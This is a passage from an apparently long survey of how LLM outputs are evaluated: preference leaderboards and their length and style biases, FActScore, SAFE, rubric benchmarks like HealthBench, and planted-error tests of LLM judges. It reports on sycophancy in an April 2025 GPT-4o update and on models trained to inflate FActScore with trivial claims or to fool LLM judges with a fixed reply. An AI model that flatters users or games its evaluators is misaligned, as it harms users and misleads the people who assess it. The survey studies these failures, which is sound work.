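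A confident tone swayed the crowd workers in this experiment even though they were marking errors, which takes more detailed judgment than an overall rating, and had been told to look facts up. Assertive texts also tended to get higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this could be partly because better texts sound more confident.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers win more often. AlpacaEval, an automatic test that imitates preference voting, made this easy to measure. An LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that just telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible could greatly change their win rates.

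Their correction fits a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

chance of a win = logistic(difference between the models + effect of length + effect of the request)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Once the program has estimated the three parts, it sets the effect of length to zero and recalculates the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been the same length.

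| Model and instruction | Usual win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no instruction | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1, no instruction | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

A wordy Claude 2.1 beats a concise GPT-4 Turbo on the usual score. Correcting for length ranks every version of GPT-4 Turbo above Claude again, but Claude still gains 12 points by going from concise to detailed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise reports that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

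Correcting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The closer match is encouraging but not decisive, because Arena's voters also favor length. The Arena team therefore applied a similar correction to human votes in August 2024, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the Bradley-Terry formula. Length mattered by far the most. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

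A later version of the formula, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also accounts for emoji and tone. The estimated effect of length was about eight times that of headings, the strongest formatting feature. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for style and tone lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

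All these corrections rely on existing votes, and nobody assigned the answers' lengths at random. A longer answer may win because it is better. The paracetamol answer is longer because it includes a warning about liver disease, which also makes it more useful, yet the formula could attribute some of the resulting votes to length. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. They propose randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

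Other platforms have adopted the approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard, running by September 2025, that corrects for length, formatting and how long the answer takes to load. Most recently, in November 2026, Chen and colleagues added a correction for voters' rising standards. It uses votes on other, unchanged models as a baseline, and it reduced the average drift in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. None of these corrections covers factual errors. A program can count the words and headings in a large set of answers, but someone has to find the errors before a formula can correct for them.

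### A fixed reply that wins comparisons

If a high rank is valuable, developers may look for ways to win comparisons without improving their models' answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes an extreme case, a "null model" that gives the same reply to every request. This model reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, even with the length correction. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, two other tests with LLM judges.

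A human voter would notice at once that the reply had nothing to do with the question, so this is a weakness of LLM judges and not of preference votes in general. The correlation of 0.98 was measured on ordinary answers, and it doesn't carry over to a reply designed to fool the judge.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Developers can also gain an advantage on a leaderboard with human voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

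Picking the highest score among several versions of a model overstates how good the model is, even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. To check this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them.

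In a published reply, Arena's organizers pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. They also rejected a simulation in which testing many versions added as much as 100 points, because it used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimated that the best of 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the gain disappears as new votes come in.

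A rough calculation supports the organizers on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. New votes would then correct its score, because their random errors are independent of the earlier ones.

Collecting new votes does not, however, remove a lead that comes from a real difference between versions, such as a more cheerful tone that voters like. The organizers see this as a benefit, because they think a good test should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if the version voters like most is also the best one for other purposes. The software developer Simon Willison made a related objection to an earlier response from Arena, arguing that letting companies choose which score to publish encourages them to game the system and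 hides how their other versions did.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena conversations raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, as the organizers noted in reply, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human votes. The organizers said any developer may test several versions and their policy had been public since March 2024. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they also promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release.

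### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most prominent case of user approval misleading a developer is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

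For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown.

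The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, with good results. Its standard tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

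The users' reactions were probably sincere, but a thumbs-up covers only one reply, and people can enjoy each flattering reply and still be worse off after a month of them. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when users react favorably.

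## Claim-by-claim and rubric scoring

Claim-level scoring checks whether each statement in a reply is true. Rubric scoring checks the reply against a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. With either method, an evaluator can trace a low score to the statements or rubric items that caused it. A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked the reply, not which of its statements are true.

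### FActScore

The best-known claim-level method is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. They tested it on biographies, which contain many specific facts that Wikipedia can confirm. The evaluator:

1. asks a model for a biography of someone with a Wikipedia page;
2. splits the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information;
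3. checks whether Wikipedia supports each one;
4. divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims, and averages the result over the biographies that the model agreed to write.

Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Human annotators applied the method to 183 people. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models, scored 42.5% and 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

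When two annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, far more often than annotators who have to find errors themselves. Agreement also drops when annotators must mark the evidence. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025), pairs of annotators highlighted the evidence for 186 claims, and the word-level F1 between their highlights was only 0.48.

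Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers that look up Wikipedia passages and ask a language model whether each claim is true. On ChatGPT's biographies, a checker that combined a small Llama model with a second statistical test came within 0.4 points of the human score, while one built on ChatGPT was 6.8 points too high. The ChatGPT-based checker was better at judging individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting false ones. The other checker accepted some false claims and rejected some true ones, and these mistakes cancelled out. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the ChatGPT-based checker came closer to the human score.

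FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. They hold reasonably well for biographies, but the third fails for medical advice, where a wrong dose matters more than a wrong brand name.

Like *LongEval*'s clause scores, FActScore measures precision, not recall. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, although GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37. Min and colleagues include an accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen.

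### Search-based checking and a score for recall

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addressed both the narrow source and the missing recall. Its checker, SAFE, has a language model split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and drop any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, the model sends a series of queries to Google Search and checks whether the results support it.

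SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE to be right 76 times. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as human annotation.

To reward answers that say more, they chose a number K of supported claims that a reader would want, and combined precision with recall:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if there are more than K

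F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The researchers reported results for K = 64 and K = 178. Suppose that one model writes a short, safe biography and another writes a long one with some mistakes:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10 | 100% | 16% | 0.27 |
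| Long | 60 | 48 | 80% | 75% | 0.77 |

The short biography scores higher on precision, and the long one scores higher on F1@64 despite its 12 unsupported claims. The F1 result depends on K, the number of facts readers are assumed to want. If K is 12 or less, the short biography scores higher on F1@K too, and the formula gives no way to choose K.

Recall at K also counts every supported claim equally, whether or not the reader needs it. A biography of Mary I with 64 true claims about her childhood would have perfect recall.

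### How the split changes the score

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner et al., 2024) uses the invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If a program splits the sentence into four claims, one for his nationality and one for each occupation, two are true and the score is 50%. If it splits the sentence into "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both are false and the score is zero.

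Wanner and colleagues tested six methods of splitting text into claims on the same biographies, which 12 models had written about 500 people. The number of claims that followed from the text ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, depending on the method, and the FActScores also changed. FActScores are therefore comparable only if they use the same splitting method.

Splitting can also introduce errors. One method turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to confirm. Only 86% of that method's claims followed from the original sentences, so the models lost points for things they had not written. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding such claims before checking the rest. Discarding them raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 comparisons.

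They also prefer methods that produce more valid claims, but a higher count is not always an improvement. FActScore's method tends to produce overlapping claims, such as "Nash earned a degree", "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" and "Nash earned a degree in mathematics in 1948". If Nash had no degree, one mistake would count three times.

A claim can also lose the context that makes it checkable. A checker can't verify "He won the award that year" without information about who "he" is. *DnDScore* (2024) reports an average FActScore of 33% for one set of claims, and a score almost 13% higher for the same biographies after a model had rewritten the claims to stand alone. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out a risk of rewriting, which is that the new claim may be true but not what the text said.

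### Trivial claims

Claim-level precision is easy to inflate with statements that are almost certain to be true. Ten versions of "Biden is a human" would make a perfect biography of Joe Biden. To find out how far a model could exploit this, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. They then scored the results with and without a filter of their own:

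| Biographies written by | FActScore | FActScore with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, without this training | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 28 points higher than the ordinary version of a much newer model. Checking claims by web search, as SAFE does, did not help, since Mistral's score rose from 61.7% to 84.8% when it stated obvious facts.

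The filter keeps a set of claims in which no claim implies another, and favors informative ones. It measures how informative a claim is by how unlikely it would be if one knew only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person:

weight = −log p(claim | obvious facts)

A claim with a probability of 95% has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6.

The filter clearly stops this kind of cheating, but its effect on ordinary answers is harder to judge. On medical questions, it cut the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and Jiang and colleagues had no human scores to show which figure was more accurate. A surprising claim is also not necessarily important. For example, a footballer's shoe size is harder to guess than his profession, but few readers need to know it.

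### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims separately ignores how they fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie to test for this weakness. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model list the events in each, shuffle them, and write a new summary as if the events had happened in the new order. In one original summary, a man is violent, and his partner then leaves him and goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

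Evaluators had to give the true summaries higher scores than the altered ones. FActScore had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. A judge that read the whole summary, a coarser method, did better but still poorly, with an AUC of 0.64. Both used GPT-4o mini, so the comparison isolates the scoring method much better than most. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

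Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, checks the claims and then compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source:

DoveScore = share of claims about events × accuracy of those claims × order score + share of other claims × accuracy of those claims

The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary's eight event claims and two other claims are all true, but 30% of the event pairs are reversed, it scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 76%, whereas FActScore would give it 100%.

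DoveScore reached an AUC of 0.65, much higher than FActScore but only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text. On the most subtly reordered summaries, it did slightly worse than the whole-text judge.

### HealthBench

A rubric can penalize an omission because its author decides in advance what the answer should contain. The most widely used medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to The Decoder, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion.

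Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation, which amounts to:

conversation score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points

One conversation can have a negative score. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, with anything below zero raised to zero.

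Here is how an invented rubric of this kind would treat the paracetamol answer, with its limit of twelve tablets, and a one-sentence answer that gives only the correct dose and daily limit:

| Criterion | Points available | Long answer with "twelve" | Short correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual dose | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives the correct daily limit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Says to leave four hours between doses | 5 | 5 | 0 |
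| Warns about other medicines with paracetamol | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Says to get medical advice after an overdose | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Mentions liver disease | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives a daily limit that is too high | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Score | 40 | 20 (50%) | 15 (38%) |

The short answer would get a FActScore of 100%, but the rubric deducts points for everything it leaves out, and the answer that could damage someone's liver still gets the higher score.

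### Small merits and dangerous errors

Heavier penalties would reverse this result, but HealthBench limits each criterion to 10 points, so in a rubric with 60 positive points, meeting one negative criterion lowers the score by at most 17 percentage points. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people set HealthBench's weights without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. The severity weights used to score translations have the same weakness.

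Rubric weights matter more if models tend to fail the highest-stakes criteria. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, cite a study of 184 weighted criteria in which models failed the highest-weighted ones most often.

A rubric can address this by making some criteria critical, so that failing any of them fails the whole answer. The answer with "twelve" would then score zero and the short answer would win. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) similarly rates how well an assistant communicates on a cumulative scale, where a conversation must meet the requirements of every lower level to reach a higher one.

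Adding a safety criterion to an ordinary checklist is a weaker safeguard. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has a model write three to six yes-or-no criteria for each case. For safety-critical decisions, one of them must check that the reply doesn't make a dangerous recommendation. If there are six criteria and they count equally, a reply that makes one can still score 83% by meeting the other five.

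However, a veto increases the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a rubric has three critical criteria and the grader wrongly fails 5% of safe answers on each one, about 14% of safe answers will score zero. The argument for a veto is based on the harm a dangerous error can do. Showing that vetoes also bring scores closer to those of experts would require a direct comparison.

### Errors that no criterion names

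A rubric covers only the issues its author thought of. The grading prompt in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) instructs the judge to consider how well a response meets the criterion, not to evaluate it in general. If the paracetamol answer also recommended a dangerous herbal remedy, and no criterion mentioned herbal remedies, the advice would not lower the score. Claim-level scoring has the advantage here because it checks whatever claims the answer makes.

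Writing separate criteria for each case reduces the problem because the author can consider what might go wrong for that patient. But criteria written for one setting can be wrong in another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, for example by replacing a foreign emergency number with 119. A language model drafted the changes, and physicians reviewed them and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

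They then graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain translation. The two versions put about 91% of model pairs in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.82). Yet 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply repeated its work. As with translation metrics, the ranking is much more reliable than the individual verdicts.

### Agreement between graders

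OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 34 criteria that recur in many conversations, and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Agreement between physicians is not a very demanding standard. In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians who judged the same responses agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, so they would typically disagree about three criteria on a rubric of 13.

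*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders from different companies, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 610 mental health conversations. The graders ranked 20 models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92 for every pair of graders. However, Gemini's scores were on average 0.12 higher than Haiku's, which is more than the gap between the models in first and fifteenth place, so scores from different graders are not comparable. The agreement in rankings also doesn't rule out errors that all three graders share.

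### Results from 2026

Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place in Flathers and colleagues' test, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176. The newest models from three companies scored lower than their predecessors, although they did better on general benchmarks. Kimi K3, for instance, scored 0.568.

Refusals affected the order within the leading group. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in 10 of the 610 conversations and scored near or below zero on them. Without those conversations, its average would rise from 0.620 to 0.631, the highest of any model. FActScore would have excluded the refusals.

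OpenAI created HealthBench Professional as a harder test, with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. According to the abstract on Wizwand, OpenAI favored cases that were difficult for its own recent models, and about a third come from physicians who were trying to make a model fail. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The best system, GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

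Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, as the paracetamol example illustrates. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes. Preference leaderboards make a similar correction.

Experts' ratings of finished answers agree with the rubric scores. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by other physicians. The model also missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context less often. These ratings support the rubrics, but they aren't independent evidence, because OpenAI ran both evaluations and uses physicians' feedback both to shape its models and to test them.

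Mistakes in running a test can also change the scores. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's HealthBench results on September 22 because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

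## LLM judges tested on planted and known errors

An LLM judge's score does not show whether the judge noticed a particular mistake, but researchers can test this by planting one. They change only one detail in an output, such as "eight tablets" to "twelve", and have the judge score both versions. They know exactly where the error is, so they don't depend on annotators to find it. The design also allows an unusually direct comparison of fine and coarse judging, because the same judge can look for the same error in a whole text or in a small part of it.

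### Errors planted in research agents' work

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on research agents, which are language models that search for information over many steps, recorded as a trajectory, and then write a report. The researchers used a language model to create 472 pairs, each with an original and a copy containing one planted error. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools such as search in 132, and in the final report in 200. Two annotators checked that each copy contained the intended error and that its original did not.

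Some of the edits are tiny. One report on crops now names selenite, a different compound, instead of selenate. Another has two citation numbers swapped. In one trajectory, the agent's next search returns to an experiment it has already covered instead of moving on to a new one.

The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if the original gets the higher score. Judges that read the whole trajectory or report did poorly. The best results among 14 models were 45.7% on reasoning errors, 54.5% on tool errors and 47.5% on reports.

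Four of the models then judged smaller pieces. For trajectories, the local judge saw the question, all the earlier steps and one step to score. For reports, it scored a passage. With a rubric, the judge gave several scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers averaged. Without one, it gave a single overall score. Each cell shows the success rate for judging the whole, then for judging locally:

| Judge | Trajectories, rubric | Trajectories, no rubric | Reports, rubric | Reports, no rubric |
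|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% → 55.7% | 22.9% → 56.4% | 38.0% → 55.3% | 32.0% → 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% → 55.4% | 25.0% → 55.7% | 32.5% → 56.9% | 12.5% → 23.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% → 21.4% | 0.0% → 34.3% | 39.5% → 45.5% | 14.5% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% → 20.0% | 3.6% → 25.7% | 14.5% → 34.0% | 10.5% → 25.4% |

Local judging did better in all 16 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. When GPT-5.4 judged reports without a rubric, however, the gain was only 2.8 points, or about six reports in 200, and could be chance. The trajectory figures seem to cover only reasoning errors, because the results for whole trajectories with a rubric are identical to those for the 140 reasoning pairs. If so, the comparison uses 340 of the 472 pairs and leaves out tool errors.

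### Ties and coarse scales

Equal scores count as a failure, which matters a great deal when judges score in whole numbers. A judge can detect that an error makes a trajectory slightly worse and still fail because it gives both versions a 7.

Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs when it read whole trajectories. It almost certainly gave nearly every pair equal scores, because a judge that scored at random and never gave a tie would succeed about half the time. A judge that ties this often can improve without detecting any errors, just by giving fewer ties. If its scores were random and tied on 30% of pairs, it would succeed on 35%, about what Qwen achieved locally. GPT-5.4's 56% is better evidence of real detection, because random scores would average at most 50%, and less if any pairs tied. Separate counts of wins, ties and losses would show how much of each gain is real.

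A tie can also be a reasonable verdict. One of the planted errors changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on mathematics. A judge could notice the slip and still think the report as a whole deserves the same score.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the logs of AI agents that place orders and look up results in patients' health records. In a sample of 40 verdicts that wrongly called a log safe, nine of the LLM judges' explanations stated that the agent had reported a value contradicting the patient's record. A judge can therefore fail such a test by missing an error or by finding it and still calling the log safe.

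### How much of the gain comes from knowing where to look

A local judge has less text to search, and if it scores only the edited step, it doesn't have to find the error, which is the hardest part of the task. *Time to REFLECT* doesn't give a rule for combining step scores into a trajectory score, and it attributes the gain to local judging making the edited part "directly visible". This suggests that only the two versions of the edited part were compared.

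In practice nobody knows which step is wrong, so an evaluator has to score them all. Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, an error lowers the score of one step by two points, and every score varies between readings with a standard deviation of one point. If the evaluator compares only the edited step, the original scores higher about 92% of the time. If it compares the totals for all 20 steps, the original scores higher only about 62% of the time, because random variation in the other 19 steps partly hides the error.

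Local judging also used a different rubric. The whole-trajectory rubric covers coherence, factual accuracy, information density and synthesis, while the step rubric covers relevance, quality and contribution. The trajectory results without a rubric avoid this difference, since both judges gave one score from 1 to 10 after similar instructions. GPT-5.4 still gained 33.5 points there, so the difference in rubrics cannot explain the whole effect.

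Ghafouri's experiment helps to separate two possible causes, because it changed the instructions while the judge went on reading the whole record. Six open-weight models judged 416 faulty records and the correct records they came from. One set of instructions asked for an overall assessment, and another asked the judge to examine each step. The measure is:

discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

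A judge that flags everything gets a discrimination score of zero. On errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, judges scored 0.80 with the overall instruction and 0.81 with the step-by-step one. On errors that changed the answer, they scored 0.69 and 0.59. Telling judges to work through the steps therefore didn't help, and may have made their discrimination worse.

The evidence available to the judges mattered far more. When they saw only the task and the final answer, their discrimination was about zero, and they flagged more than half of the correct records. These tasks took at most eight rounds, so the judges had less to search than in a long research trajectory. Still, the result suggests that local judges in *Time to REFLECT* did better because they were shown a single step, not because thinking in steps is a better way to judge.

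### Errors that depend on the whole text

*Time to REFLECT* gives conflicting accounts of how best to judge large-scale errors. Its introduction states that local judging helps most with structural failures that a judge has to trace across several stages. Its analysis by error type, which uses GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, concludes that holistic judging is better for failures that depend on wider context.

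The analysis is more informative because it compares results for each type of error, though each type has only 26 to 40 pairs. Holistic judging worked better for shallow reflection, in which an agent summarizes its findings without noticing what is missing, and for reports that drift off topic. For example, a paragraph on the design of teaching software can look good on its own even if the question was about institutions. Local judging worked better for missing evidence, poor expression, incomplete coverage and repetitive searches.

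The last of these may explain the contradiction. Repeating a search is a fault in the structure of a trajectory, but a local judge can recognize it because it has all the earlier steps and lacks only the later ones. "Local" in this study means concentrating on one step with its history in view, rather than scoring a sentence in isolation.

### Finding the step where a team of agents failed

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) compared fine and coarse judging on naturally occurring errors. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed attempts by systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs. For each log, they named the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their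 first labels and settled these by discussion, so the location of the error is less certain than in a planted-error test.

GPT-4o then searched for the same errors in three ways. It read the log all at once, or read it one step at a time and stopped at the first step it thought was wrong, or carried out a binary search, in which it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. These are averages over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

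| Method | Names the right agent | Names the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading everything at once was clearly best for naming the agent at fault, which requires comparing what several agents did. Going step by step was best for naming the exact step where the error occurred, but it beat random guessing by less than three points. When GPT-4o didn't have the correct answer to the question, all three methods were worse than random guessing at naming the step in systems built by an algorithm.

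A weakness of the step-by-step method is that one false alarm ends the search. Suppose the decisive mistake is at step 20 and the judge wrongly flags 10% of sound steps. Even if the judge were certain to recognize the mistake, it would have only a 14% chance (0.9^19) of reaching step 20. In logs with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell close to zero.

An LLM judge that reads a whole log at once can still locate a mistake approximately. In logs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, this method came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time, compared with 34% for judging step by step. Step-by-step judging came within one step more often, at 15% compared with 12%.

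Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches. GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised accuracy at finding the exact step on the hand-designed system from 7.9% to 12.3%, and kept accuracy at identifying the agent at the level of the better method. However, it used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

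GPT-4o is now an old model, and later methods do better. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on the same logs, every method tested was still much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

### Planted medical errors under rubrics and claim checks

Planted errors can also test scoring methods that fall between scoring single steps and scoring whole responses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had another model insert a single error into each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged that about 80% of the errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

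On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the rubric scores of the original and faulty answers. The AUC, which here counts a tie as half a success, was 0.60 on HealthBench and close to the chance level of 0.5 on HealthBench Professional. It was probably lower on HealthBench Professional because that benchmark has about two criteria per question in this sample, compared with 11 in HealthBench, so they are less likely to cover the altered fact. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, though the reviewing clinicians agreed that such errors matter.

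Farrow and colleagues then tried claim-level scoring with a simplified version of SAFE, the search-based checker, on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied. The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found no support for it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of errors that the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody had verified the originals, but if most are false alarms, a doctor can learn very little from a flag.

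More specific criteria helped when they stated the fact in question. On a separate set of medical questions with paired right and wrong answers, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics lowered the AUC on the hardest errors from 0.79 to 0.66 and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%.

### LLMs as span annotators

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared six models with people on three span-marking tasks. The first was to mark errors in short texts about weather, phones and football that other models had written from data. The other two were to mark translation errors and to mark propaganda techniques in news articles. The published collection has more than 40,000 annotations by models and people.

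Agreement between models and people was only moderate. On the texts written from data, three of the models mostly matched the agreement between two human annotators. On propaganda, which has 18 categories, the best model scored 0.16 on gamma, a measure of span agreement where 1 is perfect. Expert annotators had reached 0.31 with one another.

Human annotators often disagree with each other about spans, so low agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean the models were wrong. Kasner and colleagues therefore checked a sample of marks themselves, without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks to be correct, and 56.4% for models that reason before answering, compared with 45.3% for crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. The comparison with crowd workers is a little uneven, because the models' sample included propaganda and the crowd workers' did not.

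Only 24% of the characters in the models' correct marks fell inside a human mark of the same category, and 51% fell inside a human mark of any category. A test that uses human marks as the answer key would therefore count many correct marks as mistakes. Planting an error avoids this problem, at least for that error.

Cost is a strong argument for using the models. Marking 1,000 of the texts written from data cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models. o3-mini was also faster, taking 22 seconds per text compared with 129 for crowd workers. Kasner and colleagues suggest having a model mark the text first and a person correct the marks. They advise against relying on marked spans to assess omissions or overall style.

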